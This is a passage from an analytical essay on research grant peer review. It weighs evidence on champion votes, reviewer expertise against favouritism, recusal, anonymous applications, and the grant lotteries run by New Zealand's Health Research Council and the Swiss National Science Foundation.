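But a proposal with one strong supporter isn't necessarily novel. The case for champion votes depends on novel ideas being less likely to get consistently high ratings, as Carson and colleagues assume, and the evidence for this is mixed. Gallo and Schmaling's 605 reviewers disagreed more about mock critiques that described higher risks. At the medical school, however, scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the others. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers at 49 journals disagreed about novel papers about as often as they did about other papers.

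Journal reviewers can see a novel idea's results, which may settle doubts that would divide a grant panel. Still, if a panel's reviewers all dislike a novel proposal about equally, none of them will use a champion vote on it. Reviewers would then mostly use these votes to save conventional proposals that happened to split the panel.

### Lone support among rejected papers

Haining Wang's collection of papers rejected by the ICLR machine-learning conference from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, can also show whether one reviewer's enthusiasm is a good sign. Wang used several rules to choose a hypothetical set of rejected papers that the conference could have accepted each year, equal in number to 10% of those it did accept. Wang then compared how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years, using each paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions, with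 100 the most cited.

The rule meant to imitate a champion vote picks out papers with a large gap between their highest and second-highest scores. Scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 average 5, as do scores of 5, 5, 5 and 5, but the first set has a gap of 4 and the second has none. Wang adjusted the gap for the panel mean and the number of reviewers, so that it measured lone support rather than general popularity.

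| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Highest panel mean | +6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | +5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

Choosing papers by panel mean beat choosing them by lone support by 7.75 percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing by lone support did no better than choosing at random.

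Wang also compared pairs of papers from the same year with the same panel mean and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score high enough for acceptance and the other had none. Across the 698 pairs with known citations, the difference in citations was only 0.17 points, so an enthusiastic reviewer's score apparently added no useful information to the panel mean.

A real champion vote could still do better than a lottery. Wang's lone-support rule leaves out, by design, how much the other reviewers liked a paper. A reviewer with one vote would probably use it on the proposal they rated highest. That is closer to choosing by the highest single score, which did almost as well as the panel mean because papers with a very high score tend to have good averages too. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the advantage of a very high score disappeared. A funder would therefore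 probably do as well, or slightly better, by giving its extra places to the next proposals in the ranking instead of handing out champion votes.

These were finished papers, however, and an expert who sees promise in an untested plan may be drawing on a different kind of knowledge. Wang also had to infer support from scores, because ICLR reviewers did not cast votes. A reviewer who can rescue only one proposal might save the vote for one they think is exceptional, so the vote could provide information that a score does not.

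The bigger limitation is that Wang measured average citations, whereas supporters of champion votes want breakthroughs. If nine of ten rescued projects failed and the tenth founded a new field, their average percentile would look poor. Two years is also a short time to judge novel work, which is often slow to gain citations. The panel mean's lead over lone support was larger over three years, but that is still short. And Wang did not measure how novel the papers were, so the test can't show whether lone supporters pick well among unusual ideas in particular.

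The panel mean stayed ahead under three assumptions about the papers whose citations Wang could not trace, but those papers could in principle include the ones a lone supporter was right about.

Data from real votes would be better. Villum has nine years of such data, but the published study of its scheme, by Carter Bloch and colleagues, relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceived risk. The foundation could compare projects funded because of one reviewer's support with those that only just won funding through the ordinary ranking, since both groups had money to do the research.

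### Programme directors at ARPA-E

Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E, where programme directors choose which projects to fund, covers actual funding decisions and their results. According to Wang, the directors tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about and proposals that reviewers called creative. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

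This result is more encouraging than the conference data, but the two are compatible. Wang's rule uses only the scores, while a programme director also reads the proposal, the reviewers' comments and the applicant's reply, and can work out whether a low score reflects a fatal flaw or a misunderstanding. Even if disagreement among reviewers is a poor reason to fund a proposal, it may be a useful reason to look at it more closely.

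But the study can't show that the directors found breakthroughs a panel would have missed. Finding no significant harm from their choices is not evidence of a benefit. The study also followed projects over a short period, and it did not compare the directors' choices with what the same money would have bought under a lottery or a strict ranking.

Funders with discretion do not always use it to take risks. NSF once ran a programme for high-risk research in which its officers made all the decisions without outside reviews. Veugelers and colleagues report that, according to Wagner and Alexander's evaluation, the officers used only a small percentage of the money available, even though a number of the projects they funded had transformative results.

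## Whether knowing the field or the applicant helps or distorts judgement

Funders that let individuals overrule a panel usually choose people who know the field well. These people often benefit if the field does well, and they tend to know many of the applicants.

Suppose a panel is considering a plan to study how a parasite invades human cells. A reviewer who has run similar experiments has the expertise to tell whether the method is likely to work. The reviewer may also have a stake in the result, because a successful project could lead other scientists to cite the reviewer's papers more or help a rival lab overtake the reviewer's own. The reviewer may also have a personal tie to the applicant, for example as a former supervisor. Such a tie can distort judgement, but it can also inform it, since a supervisor knows how the applicant copes when an experiment fails. One reviewer can have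 the expertise, the stake and the tie all at once, and most studies can observe only one or two of them.

### Expertise and favouritism at NIH

Danielle Li, who studied NIH scores with Leila Agha, also tried to separate reviewers' expertise from their bias. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concluded that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias. A 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, gives the method and estimates in detail.

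The draft covers 93,558 R01 applications from 1992 to 2005 and 18,916 reviewers. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so the study mainly concerns expertise and stakes rather than friendship.

Better scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so simply comparing applicants whom reviewers have cited with those they haven't would confuse quality with favouritism. To separate the two, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent panel members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and write eight to ten initial assessments per meeting, while temporary members write one or two and often miss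 the votes on other applications. The two groups have similar publication records, and many scientists serve in both roles at different times. An applicant cited by one permanent member therefore has a more influential reviewer than an applicant cited by one temporary member, but probably not a better proposal.

Li also needed a way to measure the quality of rejected applications. R01 applicants often propose research that they have nearly finished, and publish it even if NIH turns them down. She matched the words in each application's title to papers the applicant published up to a year after the review, and counted those papers' citations through 2008. The grant could hardly have paid for research published so soon. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with similar scores from the same meeting, and found no significant difference in measured quality.

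In simplified form, her model is

chance of funding = *a* + *bR* + *cQ* + *dRQ*

where *R* is relatedness to permanent reviewers and *Q* is the application's quality. If reviewers favour their own area whatever the quality, *b* is positive. If they are better at telling good work from bad in their own area, *d* is positive, because quality then makes more difference to a related applicant's chances.

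The table shows how much one more related permanent reviewer added to an applicant's chance of funding, which averaged 21.4%.

| Comparison | Added chance of funding |
|---|---|
| Applicants at the same meeting | 3.3 points |
| Also with similar records and backgrounds | 1.5 points |
| Also cited by the same total number of reviewers | 0.7 points |
| Part that Li attributes to bias | 0.5 points |

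The bias helped related applicants about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality, or roughly 73 extra citations. But related reviewers also made panels better at judging quality. An extra 100 citations raised a related applicant's chance of funding by 1.09 percentage points, compared with 0.67 points for an unrelated applicant.

Li then re-ranked the applications as if panels had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 funding decisions changed, and related applicants won 4.5% fewer grants. The funded research as a whole produced 2–3% fewer papers and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports that the loss in the published version was around 3%. Letting close reviewers take part therefore brings a small gain. The differences between panels were much larger. In the worst quarter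 to third of panels, better applications were slightly less likely to win funding.

The evidence that close reviewers know more is weaker than the evidence that they favour their own area. The effect of their knowledge was clear in funding decisions but not statistically significant in scores. Li also measured quality mostly by research that was already under way, so the reviewers may have recognised good results they had heard about rather than foreseen how a plan would turn out. She got similar results with later papers that acknowledged the grant, though only funded applications can have such papers.

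The estimate also leaves out the effect on people who never apply. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might avoid a field that looks "very clubby". In *When the Experts Are Biased*, an interview with Jessica Love for a business school magazine, she added that scientists who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. A comparison of the applications NIH received would not capture either loss.

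### Harsher reviewers who still favour their field

In the medical school experiment described earlier, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. This seems to contradict Li, but a reviewer can be both harsh and well informed. Suppose a generalist gives two proposals 8 and 7 out of 10, while a specialist who has noticed a serious flaw in the second gives them 7 and 4. The specialist's scores are lower on average but distinguish the proposals better. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that using only the closest reviewers' scores would have moved proposals by more than 30 places on average in a ranking of 150. They think the specialists' ranking was more meaningful, especially among the best proposals, although they had no results to check it against.

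Differences in how the reviews were run may explain the favouritism in Li's data. The medical school's reviewers scored anonymous proposals individually, whereas NIH reviewers know the applicant's name and argue their case to colleagues. The funding line also gives NIH reviewers a reason to push for their own area. A specialist might see a proposal's flaws and still want the field to get the money.

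The two studies also measured closeness differently. Boudreau and colleagues compared subject keywords, so two scientists could count as close even if each thought the other's work was worthless. Li's reviewers had chosen to cite the applicant, which usually means they had found the work useful. So some of what she calls bias may be a preference for a way of doing science that the reviewer respects. The best available support for using specialists is still the Novo Nordisk study, in which only specialists' scores predicted results.

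### Ties to panel members

Personal ties are harder to study, because most funders keep scores and conflicts of interest confidential. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold needed a Swedish court ruling to see them for *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), which examined 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on competence, methods and relevance, and the council multiplied the three scores together.

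The paper is best known for finding that women needed far stronger publication records than men to get the same competence score, but it also found that a tie to a committee member helped applicants almost exactly as much as being male. Applicants with a tie scored 0.22 points higher for competence than applicants of the same sex with similar publications. To make up the difference, an applicant without a tie would have needed 67 more "impact points" (95% interval 29 to 105), equivalent to roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. Average competence scores were about 2.3, and the final score was competence multiplied by two other scores, so a tie would have raised the final score by around 9% even if it had no effect on the other two.

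Committee members did not score applicants they had ties to, because the council's rules forbade it. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the other, supposedly neutral members had raised their scores for a colleague's associate.

Favouritism is a plausible explanation, but their data can't rule out that the committee had better information about applicants with ties. They compared scores with past publications, and all the applicants had finished their doctorates within the previous five years, so their records were short. Applicants with ties also had stronger records on average, and the committee may have known about training or skills that had not yet led to papers. Li's method would have required knowing how the applicants' later research turned out. The sample was also small, with only about 14 applicants who had a tie.

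Later work gives the result some support. According to Sandstrom (2011), a 2008 study of 280 Swedish applications by Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten used the same definition of a conflict of interest, taken from the committee's own records, and also found that having a "friend" on the committee helped. Holst and Hägg (2017), in *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*, followed up the findings on discrimination for posts at the Karolinska Institute, but looked at applicants' gender and origin, not their ties.

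Researchers at McGill University studied 11,624 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research from 2012 to 2014. They considered reviewers' conflicts of interest, gender, experience, field and success in winning grants. According to the McGill University Health Centre's *Potential gender bias against female researchers in peer review of research grants*, such traits biased scores, sometimes enough to prevent an application from being funded. This finding covers several traits together, so it doesn't show how much the conflicts of interest mattered.

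The largest study of ties between applicants and panel members, *Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022), combined records of 233,433 grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China with the names of about 9,000 panel members. It counted a researcher as connected to a panel member if the two had worked on the same grant before. Connected researchers won more than twice as many grants when their contact sat on a panel that year. The advantage was much smaller in years when the contact was not on a panel, and almost disappeared when the contact's panel covered a different field or type of grant.

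Talent can't easily explain this pattern, because an applicant's talent doesn't change when a colleague joins or leaves a committee. Panels could still have had better information about connected applicants, as at NIH, but then the connected winners should have done at least as well as the others. Instead, after the award they published 9% fewer papers as first author and earned 15% fewer citations. These lower averages don't prove that panels held connected applicants to a lower standard, since those applicants might have been weaker as a group. But together with the timing, they make favouritism the most likely explanation.

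Charlie Mom and Peter van den Besselaar studied whether success at the European Research Council correlates with organisational proximity (sharing an institution with a panel member). Hu and Huang point out that this work, based on 2,832 observations, describes a correlation and cannot show that proximity itself changes decisions. Strong institutions produce both panel members and good applicants, so one would expect some correlation even from a fair panel.

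Li's net benefit and the losses in China therefore come from different kinds of relationship between reviewer and applicant. NIH reviewers had cited the applicant but could not be a co-author or colleague, whereas more than half of the Chinese panel members' contacts were colleagues. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives some support for treating knowledge of a topic as a qualification and a close working relationship as a conflict of interest.

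### Recusal

Most funders handle ties between reviewers and applicants by recusal, which keeps a reviewer out of decisions about certain applicants. According to NIH's *First-Level Peer Review*, reviewers with a conflict leave the room before the panel discusses the application. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research relied on reviewers to report their own conflicts. In 2015 CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported that the institutes had also asked applicants to review others in the same competition. Recusing reviewers from their friends' applications doesn't remove that conflict, because every applicant who reviews has a stake in the result.

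The Swedish fellowships provide the most direct evidence on whether recusal works, and it is discouraging: applicants still seem to have benefited when the panel member with a conflict of interest did not score them. Recusal might still have reduced the advantage. To find out, a funder would have to compare the same applications with and without recusal, which none of these studies did.

Keeping reviewers' names secret does not solve the problem either. The Chinese foundation picks its panel members only days before they meet and normally publishes their names afterwards. This makes lobbying harder, but panel members can still recognise their friends' names on the applications.

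A funder loses information through recusal, and how much depends on the number of reviewers removed. If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, losing one of five reviewers cuts the reliability of the average from 0.56 to 0.50, which is tolerable. In a small field where three of the five have ties to the applicant, only two remain, and the reliability drops to 0.33. The recused reviewers are also likely to be those who know the subject best. Karnofsky's objection that recusal would deprive him of some of his best advice is therefore strongest in small fields, but the risk that all the remaining reviewers are friends of a recused colleague is also greatest there.

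A funder could keep some of a conflicted reviewer's knowledge by letting them answer factual questions in writing but not score the application. The reviewer could then still warn that a method has already failed, for example. But this might also give a friend's praise more weight than it deserves, and the Swedish committee apparently favoured a colleague's associate even without prompting.

### Anonymous applications

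Some grant schemes, such as New Zealand's Explorer Grants, use anonymous applications. If the anonymity works, reviewers can't favour friends or famous institutions, and specialists in the field can stay on the panel.

Hiding applicants' names does not address reviewers' closeness to the topic, which affected scores at the medical school even when reviewers did not see names. A reviewer with a stake in a method can still recognise it in an anonymous proposal.

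Anonymity also hides the applicant's record, which predicted citations better than panel scores did at NIH's heart institute. A funder could have reviewers score the anonymous plan first and look at the record afterwards. This would at least show how much the plan and the record each contributed to the decision.

A recent study of the Swedish applications gives a rough idea of how closely scores based only on the text match experts' scores. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) removed personal information from 142 of the 1994 proposals and scored them with several medium-sized language models that a funder could run on its own computers. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the best model reached 0.33 using only titles and summaries. The 0.33 was 56% of the correlation between the experts'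 own scores, which implies that those scores correlated at about 0.59.

Unlike the models, the experts had seen the applicants' names and records. The gap may therefore come partly from legitimate knowledge of the applicants' competence, partly from the ties that Wennerås and Wold found, and partly from the models' own limitations. The correlations can't separate these causes. They also don't show which scores were right, since nobody compared either set with how the research turned out.

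In a small field, the bigger problem is that reviewers can often guess who wrote an application. A convincing plan usually builds on the applicant's earlier results, and R01 applicants have to describe substantial preliminary work. If ten groups could have written a proposal, a random guess would be right a tenth of the time. If only two of them have the necessary data, it would be right half the time, and a reviewer who had heard one of them present the idea at a workshop wouldn't need to guess. Applicants can hide some of these clues by leaving out unpublished results and references to earlier papers, but those help show that the project is feasible.

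Reviewers who work on the same subject as an applicant and go to the same meetings are the most likely to recognise them, so anonymity is least effective for the people whose ties it is meant to neutralise. It could even help insiders if reviewers recognise well-connected applicants and give them credit for their records, while unrecognised newcomers with equally good records get no such credit.

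## What the New Zealand and Swiss lotteries did and found

A lottery gives no advantage to applicants whom the reviewers know, but reviewers usually decide which proposals enter it. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) have both drawn lots for grants for years, and experts still made most of the decisions at both.

### Explorer Grants in New Zealand

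New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding its Explorer Grants by lottery in 2013. Liu and colleagues call it the first major government funder to allocate research money this way. Each grant was worth NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) over up to two years, and the scheme accounted for about 2% of the council's annual spending. The grants funded ideas that were too early for the council's other schemes, which expect supporting data.

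Applicants wrote anonymous six-page proposals. Three panel members read each proposal, and any who thought they recognised the applicant were supposed to hand it to a colleague. Each panel member voted yes or no on whether the research was potentially transformative and whether it was viable. Proposals with at least two yes votes entered the draw. Staff gave each of these a random number in Excel and funded them from the smallest number upwards until the money ran out.

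| Year | Applications | Declined by panels | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The panels declined 78% of the applications. Of the 86 that entered the draw, 56 won, so a proposal that passed its panel had a 65% chance of a grant. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every eligible proposal, so the draw had no effect. Only seven proposals lost a draw between 2014 and 2018. In the first round, 17 proposals competed for three grants, and this was the only round in which most of the eligible proposals lost.

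The panel stage also involved some luck. Suppose two thirds of all possible assessors would say yes to a certain proposal. Three assessors picked at random would give it the at least two yes votes needed to enter the draw only 74% of the time. If each assessor had said yes to a random 30% of proposals, about 22% would still have collected two votes, so the overall pass rate of 22% is no evidence that the assessors agreed.

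### What applicants thought of it

The council emailed 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 of them (39%) answered its survey. Of these, 63% thought a lottery was an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other types of grant, 40% favoured a lottery and 37% opposed it. Several accepted the draw only because the panel had already removed the weaker proposals. Ten suggested that other schemes could fund the outstanding proposals directly and draw lots among the remaining good ones.

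Winners were more likely to reply to the survey and more likely to approve of the lottery. In the 2013–2018 rounds, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of applicants the panel had declined. Among those who replied, 78% of winners and 44% of declined applicants found the lottery acceptable. Weighting the groups by their true sizes lowers support among applicants in these rounds from 55% to about 50%. Of the 2019 applicants, who were surveyed before they knew their results, 68% replied, and 74% of those were in favour. The 2019 result is probably the better guide to what people think of a lottery before it has helped or hurt them.

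Most respondents (75%) said the lottery had made no difference to the time they spent applying, and only 16% said they had spent less. The median applicant took ten days. Advocates of lotteries often argue that applicants would save time because polishing a proposal matters less when the final choice is random. Liu and colleagues think the likely reason most did not is that they still had to convince a panel first. The researchers add that unsuccessful applicants may save time later by resubmitting the same proposal, which the rules allow. The answers are also evidence against the worry that applicants would develop their ideas less thoroughly, although respondents may misremember how long they spent or be reluctant to admit they made less effort.

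### Did the money make a difference?

The council's draws also created an experiment, because chance separated the winners from the other eligible applicants. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. All had passed the panel stage, and the study compared those who won the draw with those who lost.

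The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers, with a 95% credible interval of 0.67 to 1.39. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. For citations the ratio was 1.06, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.43. The grants could therefore have cut the number of papers researchers published by a third, raised it by nearly 40%, or had no effect. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive in a summary by HERC, his health economics centre at Oxford, and valued the study mainly as a proof of concept.

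Judging by the width of those intervals, a similar study would need roughly 800 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% effect on citations, and about 1,200 for the same effect on papers. Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, who had proposed a lottery for NIH, wrote in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* (2016) that they strongly suspected a lack of funding would harm productivity, and that they looked forward to learning from New Zealand. The New Zealand data are too few to show whether they were right.

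There are also reasons to expect only a small effect from these grants. NZ$150,000 pays for one exploratory project, which may be a small part of what a researcher publishes in four years. Unsuccessful applicants could apply again or find money elsewhere. A deliberately risky project may well produce nothing publishable, even if it was worth funding.

A British study suggests that papers and citations may miss some effects of funding. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for an early-career award, weighting them to make the two groups as similar as possible. It found no significant difference in publications or citations, but the winners later attracted much more research income. They may have been stronger in ways the weighting missed, a problem that a lottery avoids by choosing winners at random.

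The New Zealand experiment estimated the effect of receiving a grant, not the quality of the panels' judgement. Everyone in it had already passed a panel, and the draw would have split them into two groups that were alike on average whether the panels had let through only brilliant proposals or only mediocre ones. A ratio near 1 therefore isn't evidence of how well the panels chose, and a higher one wouldn't have been either.

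### The current New Zealand rules

The Health Research Council of New Zealand still runs the scheme, with some changes. Under its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), three assessors read each anonymous application and vote on whether the research is potentially transformative, exploratory but viable, and likely to advance Māori health. A proposal enters the draw if a majority agrees that it meets all three criteria.

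The assessors now vote online and never meet. The year before, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2024), a proposal went straight into the draw only if all three assessors approved it on every criterion. The committee met to discuss proposals that split the assessors, and its members could also "rescue" others for discussion. This gave an unusual idea with one strong supporter a second hearing. The new procedure is cheaper, but two doubtful assessors can now reject a proposal without hearing from the third.

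The council has also narrowed what it will fund. It gives priority to research that would improve healthcare delivery, has a path to commercialisation, helps to develop clinician-researchers or serves the government's health targets. It excludes studies of basic biological mechanisms unless they show a pathway to better health. These limits are poorly suited to a scheme for untested ideas, because the more novel an idea is, the harder it is to say in advance who will use it. But the grant can now pay researchers' salaries, which it could not do in the 2025 round, so it may make more difference to what winners can do.

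The council's governing body considers government priorities when it gives final approval. If it ever passed over a proposal that the draw had picked, funded and unfunded applicants would no longer differ only by luck. The experiment would still be valid if researchers compared applicants by their place in the draw, whether or not they were funded.

The scheme remains small. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *NZ researchers awarded $71.4M to tackle pressing health issues* lists 15 Explorer Grants worth NZ$2.25 million, about 3% of the total awarded. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* reports that the university received seven grants in the 2026 round, including one for a plan to let community pharmacists provide HIV-prevention drugs from start to finish.

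The future of the Explorer grants is uncertain. eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026) reports that the government will abolish the council and move health research funding to a new body, Research Funding New Zealand. MBIE, the ministry in charge of science, said in *A new funding strategy for the science system* in May 2026 that there was no plan to suspend the council's funding rounds in the meantime. By late October the council had opened its 2027 rounds for larger grants but had not announced an Explorer round. That may mean little, since the 2026 round did not open until 20 November 2025.

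### The Swiss fellowship pilot

The SNSF uses chance more sparingly, to settle close calls at the funding line. It started doing this in 2019 with Postdoc.Mobility, which sends recent PhD graduates to work abroad for up to two years. Two panel members score each application from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). The foundation funds the clearly strong applications and rejects the clearly weak ones without discussion, and the panel meets to discuss the rest. During the pilot, a panel that could not choose between the last few applications could ask for a random draw.

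Trentacosti (2021), in *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, interviewed Marco Bieri, a scientific officer at the foundation, about why it draws lots. Panels sometimes had to choose between proposals that were virtually impossible to tell apart, and he feared they would fall back on irrelevant criteria or give too much weight to relevant ones. For the draw, staff write each proposal's number on a piece of paper, seal it in an opaque capsule and draw the capsules from a transparent bowl, on film. The foundation then tells applicants by letter that their proposal was decided by chance, so those who lose at least learn that it was good enough to fund.

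In the August 2019 call, 134 people applied. The foundation funded 37 applications and rejected 30, all without discussion, and the panels considered the other 67. They used a draw for only eight, of which four won. In all, the foundation funded 72 applications, one in 18 of them by lottery.

### Would the panels have needed to meet?

In *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, Bieri and three colleagues used the same call to examine what would have happened without the meetings. They ranked the applications by written reviews alone, kept the number of awards the same, and simulated a lottery among any applications whose average scores tied at the funding line. They did this once with the two panel members' reviews and once with a third expert's review added.

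| | Two written reviews | Three written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the panels, all 134 applications | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Same decision, the 67 discussed applications | 73.1% | 64.2% |
| Applications that would have entered a draw | 23 | 19 |

The figures for all 134 applications overstate how similar the two methods were. Both used the scores of the same two panel members, so they were almost bound to agree about the clear winners and losers. The 67 discussed applications are a better test. Just over half of them won, so two unrelated random selections would have agreed on about 50% of them. The two methods agreed on 64%, which is only modestly higher, though some of the disagreement must come from the simulated draws.

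Adding a third reviewer reduced agreement with the official decision. This doesn't mean that three reviews were worse than two, because the third expert played no part in that decision and their opinion could only add a reason to depart from it. Draws were more common than in the real round because averages of two or three whole numbers often tie. On a six-point scale, the average of two scores can take only 11 values.

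Without the meetings, the foundation would have saved about US$91,000 over the two calls of 2019, or 55% of the cost of evaluation, and 31 hours of meetings. Bieri and colleagues are unsure which method chooses better, since they had no results from the fellows' research. The panels funded 29 of the 48 women who applied, whereas the foundation would have funded 27 or 25 if it had gone by the written reviews. Bieri and colleagues suggest that panels may have kept in mind the foundation's aim of promoting women in research. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a panel, unlike a lottery, can weigh such an aim in a close case.

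### How the Swiss ranking model works

In the pilot, panels decided for themselves when they were stuck. Heyard and colleagues developed a statistical rule that identifies the close cases from the votes. It starts by treating each vote as a sum:

vote = *m* + *θ* + *λ* + *e*

Here *m* is the average of all votes, *θ* is how far the proposal's quality lies above or below average, *λ* is the effect of the panel member's strictness or generosity, and *e* is whatever remains. If a member usually votes half a point below colleagues, a 4 from that person counts much like a 4.5 from a typical member. Without this adjustment, a proposal could gain an advantage because the strictest member missed the vote, for example due to a conflict of interest. The model also pulls each estimate of quality towards the average, more strongly for proposals with fewer votes.

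The model gives only a range of plausible values for *θ*. So a computer generates thousands of sets of qualities that fit the votes and ranks the proposals in each set. A proposal's expected rank is its average position across these rankings, and its 50% interval is the range that covers the middle half of its positions.

Suppose there are three proposals, and the votes imply a 70% chance that A is better than B, a 90% chance that A is better than C and a 75% chance that B is better than C. A's expected rank is 1 plus the chance that B is better than A plus the chance that C is better than A, which is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 1.4. B's expected rank is 1 + 0.7 + 0.25, or 1.95, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.75, or 2.65.

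If there is money for seven proposals, the provisional funding line is the seventh-best expected rank. Proposals whose intervals cross that line enter a draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

Heyard and colleagues illustrated the method with the fellowship call of February 2020. The panels discussed 79 of the 181 submissions, and there was money for 32. The table shows what the model would have recommended for those 79, which may differ from what the foundation decided.

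| Panel | Discussed | Fund | Draw | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | none | 7 |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | none | 11 |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | none | 10 |
| Medicine | 14 | 5 | 4 for 2 places | 5 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 18 | 4 | 4 for 2 places | 10 |

Three of the five panels needed no draw because their votes separated the proposals well enough. In the other two, eight proposals would have competed for four places, the same numbers as in the 2019 call. The draws would have covered 10% of the discussed proposals and 4% of all submissions.

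The draws are this small partly because the foundation made a political choice to use 50% intervals, which leave a 25% chance that a proposal's true rank is above the interval and a 25% chance that it is below. The foundation would therefore fund a proposal outright if its interval stopped just short of the funding line, despite an almost 25% chance that its true rank was beyond the line. With 95% intervals that chance would be at most 2.5%, but the intervals would be nearly three times as wide if the uncertainty followed a bell curve.

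The same model can merge the rankings of several panels by adding a term for how generously each panel scores. Heyard and colleagues did this for 353 project proposals from April 2020, with the funding line at 106th place.

They also tested the method on invented proposals whose true ranks they knew. With ten reviewers and 50 proposals, ranking by simple averages gave a typical error of about 2.1 places, and the basic version of the model reduced this to about 1.9. The gain is small, and the simulated reviewers agreed with one another far more than most real ones do. The model's main advantage is that it shows which differences in the ranking are too small to trust.

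### Wider use in Switzerland

After the two-year pilot, the SNSF made draws an option in all of its funding schemes in 2021. It later adopted a common procedure, described in its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. Panel members score each application from 1 to 9, with 9 the best score, the reverse of NIH's scale. Nobody sees the other votes until everyone has voted. The model turns the votes into a ranking, and the foundation's Research Council then sets the funding line according to the budget. If the line runs through a group of proposals of similar quality, the council, and no longer the panel, decides whether to draw lots among them.

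Hidden votes should make the members more independent, but they vote after hearing two referees' recommendations and a discussion. According to the SNSF's factsheet for panel members, the chair may also ask members to justify a vote that is three or more points from the nearest referee's recommendation, if their reasons are not already clear. This may catch careless votes, but it gives members a reason to stay close to the referees. If the panel repeats the referees' mistakes, the model will treat the matching votes as strong evidence of quality and produce an interval that is too narrow.

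Applicants mostly accepted the draws, and some welcomed them. Panel members were more doubtful, and some worried that leaving decisions to chance would damage the foundation's reputation. Bieri told Trentacosti that the panel members' trust grew with experience. He also said the foundation used draws for very few proposals. There seems to be no published count of draws since the pilot, so it is unclear whether they are still as rare now that the model defines the groups.

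### Tests that neither funder has run

Neither funder has tested whether a lottery picks better or worse research than a panel's ranking would. New Zealand has no ranking to compare with the draw. The Swiss have one, but they have not checked whether, among the proposals that entered draws, those with better expected ranks went on to do better. Neither has funded a random sample of the proposals that its panels rejected.

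The funders presumably still have the records to do some of this. The New Zealand council could compare winners that had three yes votes with winners that had only two. If the third vote made no difference to the results, the number of yes votes would be of little use for distinguishing among proposals that had already passed. The SNSF could make the same comparison with expected ranks, but collecting enough data would take years. If each of two fellowship calls a year put eight applicants into a draw, it would take more than five years to match the number of researchers in the New Zealand study, which was itself far too small.

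Neither funder has tested whether lotteries encourage bolder proposals, though Bieri hopes they might. In New Zealand, 25% of surveyed applicants said the draw had affected how they approached or wrote their application. One had concentrated on showing that the project was transformative, knowing that nobody would rank the application. But for this scheme the funder also asks for transformative ideas, hides applicants' names and requires no preliminary data, so even if the proposals are unusually bold, the draw may not be the reason.

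## Does drawing lots pick worse research than funding the top scores?

New Zealand and Switzerland have not tested whether drawing lots picks worse research. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder could never expect to do better by drawing lots if it knew how likely every combination of review scores and true quality was.

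Once the reviews are in, such a funder can work out the expected value of every possible list of winners. A lottery picks one of those lists at random, so its expected value is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the highest. The funder therefore does at least as well by choosing the best list. This holds however the funder values results, even if it cares only about breakthroughs.

The loss can be tiny, though. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two proposals, with expected values of 1.02 and 1.00. Choosing the better one yields an expected value of 1.02, while an even draw yields 1.01, about 1% less.

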